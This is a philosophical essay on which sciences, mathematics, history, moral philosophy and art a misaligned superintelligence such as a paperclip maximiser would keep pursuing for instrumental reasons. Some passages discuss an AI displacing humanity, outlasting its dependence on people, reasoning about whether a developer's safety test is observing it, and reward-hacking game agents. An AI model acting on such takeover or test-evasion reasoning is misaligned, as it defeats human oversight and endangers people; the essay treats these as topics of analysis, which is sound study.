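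His term "technological perfection" also suggests that the work could be completed. No engine can do more work than the energy in its fuel allows, and no signal can travel faster than light. As an AI's machines approached such limits, it would have less and less to improve, though it would still have to make repairs and adapt old designs to new places.

### Physics

An AI that builds machines needs to know how materials behave, how to get energy and how to compute using little of it. It would therefore have the same reasons to continue these parts of physics as to continue engineering. Fundamental physics, the search for the basic constituents of matter and the laws that govern them, is less certain to help but could bring larger benefits. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might exploit physical phenomena that nobody has discovered yet. A new source of energy, for example, would improve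 everything the AI made, so even a small chance of finding one could justify enormous experiments.

In a 2004 letter to The New York Review of Books, the physicist Brian Greene wrote that the search for the universe's elementary ingredients and deepest laws may one day end, since the laws seem to become simpler and more unified the deeper physicists look. He insisted that a final theory would be a beginning for science, because it would leave psychology, biology, chemistry and even much of physics unsolved. A misaligned AI would continue only part of this remaining work. For example, it would want to predict how an alloy cracks but might have no reason to explain why snowflakes differ.

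An agent that plans over billions of years needs cosmology. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) proposes that an advanced civilisation would respond by enclosing stars in structures that capture their energy, then using that energy to push the stars towards its home region, where gravity would hold them together. The proposal assumes that current ideas about dark energy are approximately correct.

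*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) recommends that a civilisation move to a rich cluster of galaxies, where gravity already holds a huge reservoir of fuel, instead of moving stars. It argues that we know of no technology for moving stars, and that stars like the sun shine for only about ten billion years. The fuel in a cluster could keep a civilisation warm for up to ten trillion years. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) describes a third option, which is to turn distant matter into radiation where it is and beam half of that radiation home to a receiver such as a black hole.

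An AI's best plan for collecting energy depends partly on how dark energy will behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can gather stars now and get 100 units of energy whatever dark energy does. If it waits instead, it will get 20 units if the expansion keeps accelerating, and 150 if dark energy fades and the galaxies stay within reach. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of fading. Waiting is then worth 33 units on average, so without further information it should gather stars now. If it could find out first, it would gather in nine cases out of ten and wait in the tenth, for an average of 105. The investigation would therefore be worth 5 units, even though it would probably confirm the plan the AI already had. That is 5 per cent of the energy the AI would get by gathering now, enough to build and run a great many telescopes. The AI would have to investigate quickly, though,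 because more galaxies move out of reach while it observes them.

Much of the rest of cosmology fails the same test. Once the AI knows how the universe will expand and where the matter is, it has little reason to study how a particular galaxy got its spiral arms, and even less to study the details of regions it can never reach. Choosing between interpretations of quantum mechanics that predict exactly the same observations seems equally useless, though this is uncertain. On the many-worlds interpretation there are other branches of reality, and a paperclip maximiser might care whether they exist because they could contain paperclips.

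### Fossils

The usual guess leaves out the descriptive sciences, which record what particular things exist and what happened to them. Palaeontology is a good test case because it is clearly a science and few people study it for its usefulness.

An AI would have some use for fossils. They contain evidence about past mass extinctions, including the asteroid impacts and climate changes that might threaten whatever the AI keeps on the earth's surface. They also show how long evolution took to produce complex animals, which bears on how likely the AI is to meet rivals elsewhere. The AI would usually learn more about useful chemistry and materials from living organisms, because their molecules are still intact.

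None of these uses requires a complete account of ancient life. After the AI has examined ten thousand trilobites, the next one will hardly change its estimates. But a palaeontologist wants to know how a particular animal lived, and may be delighted by a new species even if it fits every existing theory.

An AI that planned to mine the earth would destroy the fossils, so it would have to decide beforehand whether to study them. As the earlier calculations showed, an AI with vast resources can pursue projects that are unlikely to prove useful, and scanning the rocks as it dug them up might take only a tiny share of those resources. It would most likely survey the fossil record once, perhaps far more thoroughly than human palaeontologists would have, and then stop studying it. It would probably treat much of botany and geology the same way. It would keep forecasting the weather a little longer,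 as long as it owned anything that a storm could damage.

### Hardy's useless mathematics

Any agent that has to compute, plan or act under uncertainty can use algorithms, optimisation and probability theory. Pure mathematics far from any application is harder to judge. In 1940 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy divided mathematics into a useful part, which he found dull, and a "real" part, which he considered beautiful but of almost no practical use. The useful part was roughly what a good engineer or a moderately good physicist would want to know. Hardy counted number theory, relativity and quantum mechanics as useless, and he took comfort that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity.

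Hardy's three examples have all since become useful. Number theory provides ciphers that protect bank payments and military messages, satellite navigation has to correct its clocks for relativity, and engineers use quantum mechanics to design lasers and computer chips. Hardy had allowed that time might change his examples. He also defined useful knowledge as knowledge likely to add to human comfort now or in the fairly near future. An AI that planned for billions of years would have no reason to accept that time limit.

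Cryptography, the most famous application of number theory, would be much less useful to a singleton than to a bank. People encrypt messages because other people want to read them, and a singleton has no serious rivals. It might still want to verify that an instruction reaching a distant probe came from itself, particularly if it feared that some of its copies would develop goals of their own.

Other cases would matter to any AI. Rowlett (2011), in *The unplanned impact of mathematics*, collected seven stories from members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics about theories that turned out to have unexpected uses. William Rowan Hamilton discovered quaternions, a four-dimensional number system, in 1843. By the end of the century most mathematicians preferred other methods and regarded quaternions as a beautiful dead end, but programmers now use them to rotate objects in robotics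 and computer graphics. Einstein used Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces in general relativity about sixty years after Riemann developed it. Topology grew out of a puzzle about the bridges of Königsberg that Leonhard Euler solved in 1735, and had few practical applications before the 1990s.

Modem design provides an example of such a transfer. The engineer Gordon Lang wanted to send data over noisy telephone lines. He described each signal by a list of eight numbers, which makes it a point in eight-dimensional space. Noise shifts the point a little, so each signal needs a small sphere of empty space around it for the receiver to recognise it. Packing the spheres more tightly makes room for more signals. Mathematicians had already studied a remarkably dense packing in eight dimensions for its own sake, and Lang used it in a modem in the 1970s. An AI that sent messages between the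 stars would face the same problem.

Rowlett concludes that nobody can guarantee in advance which pure mathematics will find a use, and that we should let mathematicians follow their curiosity and wait. An AI deciding how much pure mathematics to do would also need to know how often such work goes unused. We can't estimate that from Rowlett's stories, because he asked for successes, which leaves out the theorems that never found a use.

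Even if pure mathematics often turned out to be useful, a misaligned AI might not build up a stock of theorems beforehand. Rowlett fears that without such a stock, we won't have the right piece of apparently pointless mathematics when we need it. That fear is reasonable for humans, who can take a century to develop a theory. But an AI that could invent quaternions in an afternoon could wait until it needed them to calculate rotations.

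Putting off mathematics until it is needed has two drawbacks. First, people sometimes have to know the relevant mathematics already to see that they can solve a problem. An engineer who had never heard of sphere packing, for example, might not have thought of signals as spheres. An AI would therefore benefit from a broad survey of mathematics, including parts with no obvious use. Second, a late discovery improves less of what the AI does. Arbital notes that an agent that intends to think about technology has reason to do so early, so that it can use each invention more often. Both are reasons to do a great deal of pure mathematics early, but not to continue it forever.

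### Is there always more worth knowing?

The physicist Freeman Dyson hoped that inquiry would never end. In *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), he wrote that if a finite set of equations described all of physical reality, he would feel that the Creator had been "uncharacteristically lacking in imagination". In Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, John Horgan recalls Dyson's guess that a mind that had spread through the entire universe would be a scientist, with an endless task because knowledge is infinite. Horgan finds it hard to imagine a cosmic mind fussing over puzzles in mathematics or physics.

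Dyson based his confidence partly on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in the 1930s about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a computer could in principle check. Feferman (2006) outlines the proof in *The nature and significance of Gödel's incompleteness theorems*. If a system contains enough arithmetic, we can assign a number to each of its sentences and proofs. We can then construct a sentence D that is nominally about whole numbers but is true exactly when the system does not prove D. If the system did prove D, it would also prove that D is provable, which amounts to proving that D is false, so it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore never proves D, which means D is true. We can add D as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will have its own unprovable truth.

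In a 2004 review of one of Greene's books, Dyson extended this to physics. He argued that the laws of physics are a finite set of rules that include the rules of mathematics, so physics must be inexhaustible too. Feferman replies that the unprovable sentences are about arithmetic, and that the specifically physical laws could still be complete. In *Freeman Dyson on Inexhaustibility*, a short post to a mailing list, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2004) imagines physicists who live inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. They could discover the rule, or at least guess it, and would then have no fundamental physics left to do, but their mathematics would be as inexhaustible as ours.

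Feferman also conjectures that all the mathematics that science can apply fits into a system that proves no more about arithmetic than the standard axioms of arithmetic do. If he is right, an engineer, whether human or AI, can ignore the endless need for new axioms.

Dyson's conclusion still holds in another form, which Feferman thinks matters more in practice. Infinitely many theorems follow from any choice of axioms, and mathematicians have proved only finitely many. Dyson replied in The New York Review of Books that he was grateful to learn we don't need Gödel to convince us that science is inexhaustible.

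But an infinite supply of truths can be of limited use. There are infinitely many facts about addition, for example, and a shopkeeper needs only a few of them. For an AI with limited resources, we can even put an upper limit on the value of everything it doesn't know. Suppose that physics allows at most M paperclips from the matter the AI can reach, and that its present plan will produce 99 per cent of M. Then all the remaining truths together, including infinitely many theorems, are worth at most 1 per cent of M. This limit falls whenever the plan improves, and eventually the AI would lose more paperclips by starting another project than it could possibly gain.

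A misaligned AI might take a very long time to exhaust the gains from further research. Arbital uses 10<sup>55</sup> as an illustrative figure for the number of paperclips an AI could make from the stars within reach. If its plan were within a trillionth of that maximum, the AI could still gain up to 10<sup>43</sup> paperclips by thinking further. It also couldn't be certain of the maximum, since some undiscovered phenomenon might raise it. For that reason, the AI might keep studying fundamental physics after it had stopped studying many practical subjects whose limits it already understood.

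### Three final goals

A paperclip maximiser treats all of this work as a means to paperclips. Bostrom's AI that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi would need much the same physics, with more emphasis on computers. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, so this AI might put off much of its calculation until the universe had cooled. It would then need to know even more about the distant future than the paperclip maximiser would.

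The mathematics that a misaligned AI had reason to continue would depend on its goal. In 1914 Srinivasa Ramanujan published several formulas for pi, and David and Gregory Chudnovsky later found a related one that gives about fourteen more correct digits with each term. A paperclip maximiser would have little use for this formula, but it would be vital to an AI whose goal was to compute pi. Even that AI would have no reason to investigate what mathematicians most want to know about the digits, such as whether all ten occur equally often in the long run, unless the answer helped it calculate faster. Once it was sure it had the best method, it would just keep using it.

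An AI whose final goal was to prove theorems could never run out of them, so Dyson's point applies to it fully, although this case would also violate premise 1 if proving theorems counts as a human project. Its behavior would depend on how the goal counted theorems. If they all counted equally, it would do best with the easiest ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3. If it could choose its own axioms, it should choose contradictory ones, because in standard logic a contradiction lets you prove any statement in a few lines.

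Its makers could block these tricks by fixing the axioms and counting only theorems that have no short proof. But difficult theorems can still be boring. Feferman points out that even Gödel's unprovable sentence was contrived for its purpose and has no mathematical interest. The theorem prover could work for trillions of years and rarely produce anything a mathematician would want to read. Even its better proofs might not continue human mathematics.

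The table compares how long each AI would have reason to keep up four kinds of work.

| Work | Paperclip maximiser | AI computing pi | AI proving theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials, energy and computing | Until its machines are close to physical limits | The same, mainly for computers | The same, mainly for computers |
| Cosmology | While the answers could still change its plans | The same | The same |
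| Palaeontology | One survey | One survey at most | One survey at most |
| Number theory | An early survey, then as problems arise | Until it has the best method | As long as its energy lasts, if such theorems count |

### How long the research would last

Premise 3 is true of the parts of these fields that any agent building or computing on a large scale would need. It is false of engineering for human comfort, which a misaligned AI could drop at once, and of physical questions that have no bearing on any decision. Mathematics far from any application is an intermediate case, because the AI would probably explore it widely for a while and later return to it only when it needed the results to solve a problem.

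Even some useful parts of these fields would stop producing new knowledge. A paperclip maximiser would use metallurgy for as long as it made paperclips, but it would research metallurgy only while it expected to find a better method. Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake lover explored for a million years before it settled on a recipe. If a paperclip maximiser also took a million years to perfect its methods, and then had fuel for the ten trillion years that *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* describes, discovery would take up about one ten-millionth of its history. For nearly all the rest, it would apply physics it had worked out long before, perhaps with an occasional investigation when something broke.

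## History and moral philosophy as knowledge of other minds

Premise 4 of the argument from usefulness puts history and moral philosophy among the projects that a misaligned AI would drop. The best objection is that such an AI may have to deal with other minds. To bargain with other agents, or guess what they will do in a hundred years, it would need to know what they value and how they tend to behave. Historians and moral philosophers have collected a great deal of material on both subjects.

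Those minds might be the humans the AI still depends on, rival AIs, civilisations elsewhere in the universe, or whoever is running a simulation that contains it.

### Humans and rival AIs

A misaligned AI would probably need people until it had robots of its own, because people would run the power stations and chip factories, and a government could cut off its electricity. Surveys and people's messages would give it better evidence than history about how people behave on ordinary days, but history is more useful for rare events. If the AI wanted to know whether a threat would make a country give in, it couldn't safely run the experiment, but it could compare the bombing of London in 1940 and 1941, which did not make Britain surrender, with cases in which countries surrendered quickly. It would want a good historian's explanation of the difference, because dates alone wouldn't help it predict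 the next case.

This reason disappears once the AI no longer needs people. It might still face rival AIs, though, and knowing where they came from would help it predict them. Bostrom points out that we can predict what goal an AI will pursue if its designers were competent and we know who they were and what they wanted. An AI made by copying a human brain into software may have inherited that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancements could have corrupted them. An AI with a rival would therefore have reason to study the companies, governments and training methods that produced it. It could study its own origin for the same reason, since it may not know exactly what its training did to it.

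Diplomatic history would probably be less useful. Human negotiators can't read each other's minds, so they rely on inspectors and reputations. Bostrom suggests that an AI might instead adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it has this goal. AIs that could do this could enforce agreements that no human government could.

### Civilisations elsewhere

Humanity is the only technological civilisation anyone has observed, so human history is the only direct evidence of how long creatures with language take to get from farming to computers, and of how often they destroy themselves on the way. Fossils can help an AI estimate how often complex animals evolve, but not either of these.

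Human history contains several partly independent cases of social development, which together are better evidence than one. People took up farming separately in several parts of the world and invented writing separately in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica. Institutions that arose independently several times, such as cities and taxes, are more likely to exist on other planets than those that arose once. An AI interested in aliens would therefore have reason to study even societies that had little influence on the modern world, though its evidence would still come from one species on one planet.

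The AI would also have to allow for selection bias, because it exists only because one civilisation lasted long enough to build it. It would observe one such civilisation whether most get that far or hardly any do. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this kind of bias.

Bostrom expects evolved aliens to have motives related to things like food, injury, predators and offspring. Members of a social species might also be loyal to their group, resent freeloaders and care about their reputations. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, recommends estimating the values of an advanced alien civilisation by starting with human values and asking whether biological and cultural evolution would tend to favour them elsewhere. He is sure that extraterrestrials care less than we do about the Bible or the United States, but he thinks many of them probably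 care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent ones who could return a favour.

Oesterheld found little earlier work on the values of extraterrestrials, and he doesn't expect a journal on the subject, because untestable speculation about aliens doesn't help an academic's reputation. An AI wouldn't have that concern, and if it had ample resources, it could use some on research that is unlikely to prove useful. Even a small chance of meeting another civilisation could therefore justify a thorough study of the human past, at least before the AI did anything that destroyed the evidence.

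### A possible simulator

In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that a superintelligence may think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation, and that another superintelligence generates everything it observes. He refers to his simulation argument. Very roughly, if advanced civilisations run enormous numbers of simulations containing minds like yours, then most minds with experiences like yours are simulated, and you should suspect that yours is too. An AI about to take over a planet might be especially suspicious, because later historians would want to reconstruct such an event and AI developers would want to test it in advance.

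According to Bostrom, the possibility of being in a simulation could give an AI various instrumental reasons for action, depending on which kinds of simulation it thinks it is most likely to be in. Bostrom gives no examples, but a developer testing whether an AI was safe might switch it off for killing its makers, and a historian reconstructing a particular century might stop the program when the century ended. The AI would therefore have reason to find out who builds simulations and why. If the builders came from a civilisation like ours, human history would be evidence about them.

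The simulation argument gives the AI a fairly good reason to investigate possible simulators, but only a weak reason to keep any particular project going for their benefit. Suppose that keeping a university open would use a millionth of the AI's resources, and that some possible simulators would shut the AI down for closing it. If the AI counts simulated paperclips as paperclips, it would lose everything in a shutdown, so keeping the university open seems worthwhile if the chance of such a simulator is more than one in a million. But another simulator might shut down AIs that waste resources on universities. The AI should therefore keep the university open only if the probability of the first kind of simulator exceeds that of the second by more than about one in a million, and it may have no idea which is larger.

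### Four parts of moral philosophy

Moral philosophers try to predict what people value, work out how agents with different aims can cooperate, clarify their own goals, and find out what is right. They share the first two tasks with psychologists and economists. An AI might have a use for only some of these four tasks.

An AI that depends on people has reason to predict what they value. Oesterheld describes a study by Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked people to imagine society in 2050 after some change, such as the legalisation of marijuana or a large increase in the number of atheists. Participants expected many different effects, but only their view of whether the change would make people more caring and moral reliably affected their support for it now. An AI that wanted public support for a plan might find that result more useful than a proof that the plan was just. It could also treat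 philosophers' thought experiments as data. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, 68 per cent of philosophers would switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and 8 per cent would not. The AI could use these numbers without deciding who is right, though that might not count as doing moral philosophy.

A theory of cooperation would be useful to an AI that had to reach agreements with people or other AIs. Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that artificial agents could reason about a social contract, meaning terms of cooperation that benefit everyone and that everyone would keep. They would need to foresee the results of their actions, weigh benefits and harms, make commitments and regulate their own behaviour, but they wouldn't need emotions. He compares them to companies and governments, which have no feelings of their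 own but still negotiate and keep contracts. An AI that needed an agreement might study fairness closely, because the other side might reject an unfair offer.

An AI might need to clarify its goals even if there were no other minds to deal with. Bostrom mentions that an agent may have to restate its goals when it changes its ontology, its basic account of what exists. Doctors faced a small version of this problem when ventilators began to keep bodies breathing after the brain had stopped working, and they had to decide what they meant by "alive". A paperclip maximiser might have to decide whether a simulated paperclip counts, or whether a bent wire is still a paperclip in a universe without paper. If it found out that the universe was infinite and already contained infinitely many paperclips, making more would not increase the total, so it would need another way to compare outcomes. Philosophers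 have asked similar questions about whether a copy of a person is the same person, and whether anyone can improve an infinite world, and the AI might be able to reuse some of their arguments.

A misaligned AI's goals might also conflict. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* argues that there is a realistic possibility that a superintelligent AI would be unable to act because it had adopted conflicting goals. An AI that foresaw this would have good reason to resolve the conflict first, but it might resolve only as much as it had to. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to delete part of its goals if that part takes a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter. An AI would also usually have no reason to work on a case that will never happen, though a human philosopher might spend a career on one.

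### Cooperation without contact

An AI might also have reason to learn the values of agents it could never meet. Oesterheld's paper makes the best-known argument for this, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

He begins with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply with C or D, and they can't communicate. Anyone who replies C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and anyone who replies D gets $5. Whatever the others do, you will be $5 richer if you choose D. But each person gets $38 if everybody chooses C, and only $5 if everybody chooses D.

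Now suppose the letter adds that all twenty of you think alike about strange problems like this one. Oesterheld argues that you should choose C, because your choice is evidence about what people who think like you will choose, even though it doesn't cause their choices. The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. If your choosing C makes each of the others more likely to choose it by some amount d, you give up $5 and can expect an extra 38 × d dollars from them. C is better if d is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million other players, d would only have to be more than one in 400,000.

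The universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe and may contain a vast number of agents, some of whom reason about such problems as we do. Oesterheld is willing to assume that 99.99 per cent of them have never heard of the idea and that their choices are uncorrelated with ours. If a billion others remained, and your cooperation raised the probability that each would cooperate by 1 percentage point, you could expect ten million more to cooperate.

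These agents would want different things, so they could gain by helping one another. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering is left. She can achieve either one more unit of her own goal or 100 units of the goals of distant agents who value happy societies that make art and do science. A distant art lover, whose world is already full of interesting things, could relieve a lot of suffering while giving up little of what she values. If the two reason alike, each can expect to do better by helping the other, even though they can't communicate or check that the other has helped.

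A paperclip maximiser could follow the same reasoning. It might devote some resources to what distant agents want, expecting similar agents elsewhere to make paperclips. It would first have to learn what they want, and human history and moral psychology would be among its few sources of evidence. It might keep some human art and science going for distant agents who like such things, without liking them itself. Bostrom observes that an agent that reasons this way might adopt altruistic final goals, but could get the same result by acting as if it had them.

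The argument rests on several disputed assumptions. Causal decision theorists think you should choose an action for its effects, and they would reply D to the letter. They can point to cases where treating your own choice as evidence seems foolish. Suppose that most people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, but only because a gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. The gum itself gives some protection, so it would be silly to give it up to avoid bad news about your genes. Oesterheld replies that the correlation in the gum case comes from a gene, whereas in the game it comes from the players' shared way of reasoning. That difference is real, but the two sides disagree about whether it justifies choosing C, and nobody knows which side a misaligned AI would take.

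The strength of the correlation is uncertain too. For two agents who can each help the other, Oesterheld shows that cooperation pays if

b / c > 1 / (p − q)

where c is what each gives up, b is what each receives from the other, and p and q are the chances that the other cooperates if you do and if you don't. If the other agent makes the same choice as you 80 per cent of the time, b has to be more than five-thirds of c. But no one has a reliable method for estimating p and q for minds in other galaxies. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on the subject includes a later piece that asks whether human choices are analogous to those of AIs at all. The Center, whose predecessor organisation did some of the early research, says the subject is not currently one of its priorities.

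To gain from this kind of cooperation, an agent must also care about what happens far away. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to maximise paperclips in its "future lightcone", the region its actions could ever affect. Paperclips that strangers made outside that region would be worthless to it. An AI that valued paperclips wherever they were could take part.

Finally, the AI has to know what distant agents want in enough detail to help them. That would be difficult if Yudkowsky is right that a future missing one essential ingredient loses nearly all of its value. Oesterheld answers that people help each other without a complete description of anyone's values. He also expects many long-lasting civilisations to create superintelligent AIs, whose values may differ from those of their makers. The agents that reason most like a misaligned AI may therefore be other misaligned AIs. In that case,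 the most useful part of human history might be how people recently trained AIs and what went wrong.

### Asking what is right

A paperclip maximiser has reason to care what people believe about morality, because their beliefs affect what they do, but it seems to have no reason to care whether those beliefs are true. If an infallible oracle offered to tell it whether killing people for their atoms is wrong, the answer would have no value to it, because it would do the same thing either way.

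A possible exception comes from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts just as there are scientific ones. Some moral realists also think that any rational agent that investigated morality would eventually discover these facts and act on them. If most advanced civilisations had done so, an AI could predict what they wanted by working out what is right, which would give it an instrumental reason to do moral philosophy in earnest. However, the AI would itself be a counterexample, since it reasons well but doesn't act on the moral facts. It would need some reason to think that other capable minds were different.

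Oesterheld doubts that such minds would agree. He imagines twenty sadists playing the letter game for hours of torturing someone instead of dollars. If they reason well about cooperation, they will all choose C, which leads to more torture than if they had all chosen D.

Railton's argument raises a more serious doubt about whether the paperclip maximiser is a realistic example. He suggests that the abilities to respond well to evidence and to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, leaving ethics out of a very capable system would damage its other abilities. He points to psychopaths, who are reputed to be coldly rational but show serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He admits that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but he thinks that exploiting a community of inquirers is easier than building one,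 and that communities are most effective when their members don't act purely out of self-interest. For instance, self-driving cars would learn much faster if they all shared their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

This is good evidence that ethics and intelligence develop together in humans, but it is less clear that the evidence applies to a misaligned AI. The same brain damage might impair both conscience and attention even if neither depends on the other. An AI could learn from the writings of human communities without belonging to one, and its copies could share all their data simply because they have the same goal.

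*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) replies to Railton and others by distinguishing between understanding morality and caring about it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have paperclips as its only goal. It could reconsider that goal, but like Yudkowsky and Soares's cube maximiser, it would have no motive to change it. Dung accepts that smarter people should generally be better at moral reasoning, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported Nazism. Exceptions included the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark. But all of these scientists were humans who grew up among other humans, so their example is little evidence about a mind with a different kind of upbringing.

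An obvious objection to Dung is that people change their goals after thinking about them. He replies that a person's final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers seem to show that people can at least overrule them. His stronger reply is that developers can train a sophisticated AI system to pursue almost any reward, including a meaningless one. They usually train AI systems with reinforcement learning, in which they specify a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles forever because that earned points. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system with much more general abilities on an equally wide range of rewards. If they couldn't, Railton might be partly right.

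A different argument appeals to moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If there are moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them, internalism seems to imply that it would want to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If an AI said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it would still have killed everyone. If the internalist is right, though, such an AI could only investigate what people would call right, not what is right.

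In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways in which greater intelligence might lead an AI to behave morally: moral behaviour might serve its other goals, it might have a lasting benevolent disposition, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think that without deliberate design these are either insufficient or unlikely. Developers could try to design an AI that behaves morally. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*, Railton says that humanity has no single value system to give to machines, and suggests that the aim could be to enable a machine to learn the most justified one. An AI that wanted to find and follow the most justified values would have good reason to ask what is right, but it would not satisfy premise 1.

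### A singleton that meets no one

A misaligned AI that had displaced humanity, had no rivals and never detected another civilisation would no longer have to predict voters or negotiate treaties. It might still have to coordinate copies of itself millions of light years apart. Human empires often lost control of distant colonies, whose colonists had interests of their own. Copies that shared a final goal would have less to disagree about, so the AI might learn more from the theory of error correction than from the history of empires.

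A misaligned AI could never be certain that there were no other intelligent beings, so it would have reason to keep what it had learned from human history in case it met some. It would have less reason to do new historical research, since one exhaustive survey would probably be enough, as with fossils. Human historians return to familiar sources because each generation is curious about different things, but the AI would return to them only if it needed to answer a new question to carry out its plans.

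However long the AI went without meeting anyone, simulators and distant cooperators might still exist. If it took them seriously, it could keep refining its guesses about what they wanted as long as those guesses might still affect its decisions.

The AI's need to clarify its own goals would be the least speculative of these reasons, because it doesn't require anyone else to exist. The AI might have nothing to clarify for most of its history, but if it discovered after a billion years that matter was not what it had thought, it might have to decide again what counted as a paperclip.

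## Art and religion as means

A misaligned AI could treat a painting or a prayer as evidence about the people behind it, just as it would a letter or a tax record. But people don't paint or pray mainly to find things out, so premise 4 needs a different test here. We could ask whether an AI would need something to serve the same purposes that art and religion serve for people, and whether it could achieve them with fewer resources, but nobody has settled what those purposes are. Some researchers think art evolved to attract mates, some think it holds groups together, and some think it only gives us pleasure.

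### Art as courtship

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, argues that art, music and humour evolved mostly through mate choice. He relies on the biologist Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which holds that because unhealthy animals gain by looking healthy, a signal of health is reliable only if they can't produce it. A starving peacock can't grow a large tail. Male bowerbirds build bowers and decorate them with flowers, shells and feathers. The female mates with the builder whose bower she likes best, then raises the chicks in a plain nest of her own. Among humans, both sexes are choosy and both show off. Miller points out that people know about 60,000 words on average, although astronomy textbooks have been written in Basic English, an artificial language with only 850. He concludes that most of our vocabulary is there to impress.

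According to Miller, selection for usefulness tends to produce the same efficient solution in many unrelated species, whereas sexual selection produces extravagant traits that are often unique to one. If he is right that art evolved through sexual selection, it is close to the opposite of a convergent instrumental goal. Very different agents would develop engineering independently, but art would be a trait that humans happened to evolve. An AI that reproduced by copying its software would have no mates to attract, so it would lack this reason to make art.

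The evidence for Miller's theory is thin. Sorokowski, Kowal and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the art as adaptation hypothesis through artistic practice and reproductive success*, interviewed 231 men of the Asmat and Kamoro peoples of Papua, 101 of whom were woodcarvers. The carvers averaged 4.45 children and the other men 3.64. Some of this difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, but it disappeared once they also allowed for conscientiousness, creativity and coordination. They couldn't tell whether carving makes men more creative or creative men take up carving, and they call their results mixed. They also cite a large twin study that found a very weak correlation (0.09) between men's musical achievements and their number of children.

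Mendoza Straffon (2021), in *The Peacock Fallacy*, doubts that people choose mates for their genes at all. She reinterprets a study of creativity and attraction, arguing that its participants were drawn to artists' success and high status rather than their creativity. Following the economist Thorstein Veblen, she sees art as a way to gain and display prestige. This matters for AI because an AI without mates might still have peers whose opinion affected what it could get.

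### Display among many AIs

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers what competition would do to such displays. He imagines a society of uploads, human minds running as software, which can copy themselves almost instantly. The population grows faster than the economy until everyone lives near subsistence. Uploads that spend time on dancing, literature or jokes then lose ground to those that only work. The fittest way of life might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some measure of output. Bostrom also lists scientific discovery among the threatened pleasures, meaning discovery that people enjoy for its own sake. He presents this future as a possibility, not a prediction, to undermine the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value.

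Bostrom doubts that competition among advanced minds would preserve art, though he can't rule it out. Competing animals show off a great deal, but much of this display serves sexual selection, and advanced minds may reproduce without sex. They may also have more efficient ways to prove what they are, just as a bank today would rather see a customer's statements than an expensive watch. Extravagant displays also need not be worth having. For example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest destroyed huge amounts of their own wealth in public at potlatch ceremonies.

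Easy verification could remove an AI's reason to prove its power through magnificent displays, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that an AI would gain 100 units from an alliance if others believed it was powerful. A magnificent display would take 40 units of a powerful AI's resources, but a weak AI would need 120 to match it. The weak AI would lose 20 units by pretending, so others can trust the display, and the powerful AI ends up 60 units ahead. If the powerful AI could instead use 5 units to have an honest auditor inspect it, it would end up 95 units ahead and have no reason to put on a display.

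Display could become useful again if AIs could not inspect one another reliably or safely. An AI that opened its code to an auditor might reveal a weakness, and the auditor might be working for a rival. Competition among many AIs could therefore produce displays that use a lot of resources, but probably not art, because a good signal is hard to produce and easy to check, and people disagree about which art is good. Bitcoin already uses a more suitable signal. Computers on its network compete to find a number that passes an arbitrary mathematical test. Finding the number takes a great deal of electricity, but anyone can check it in a moment. An AI could prove how much computing power it had in much the same way. Bostrom wonders whether future signals would resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak, and this one seems to have little of the song's beauty.

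Bostrom thinks only a singleton could reliably protect the activities we value from competition, for instance by taxing minds that only work and subsidising those that also play. It could accept the loss of output because it would have no rivals. But a misaligned singleton would also need a reason to accept that loss.

*After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Kanad Chakrabarti's essay on whether a superintelligence could make and enjoy art, adds that a singleton might have nobody to address. If there were several AIs, they might show one another their source code, which would communicate more clearly than art. Chakrabarti nevertheless thinks they might create for reasons we can't foresee. They might build planetary monuments, simulate their human ancestors much as we visit museums, or make beautiful things to improve the lives of less advanced beings. An AI might also have some equivalent of pleasure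 and create "just because". Several of these suggestions depend on the AI loving creation or caring about others, which would give it reasons to make art besides its usefulness.

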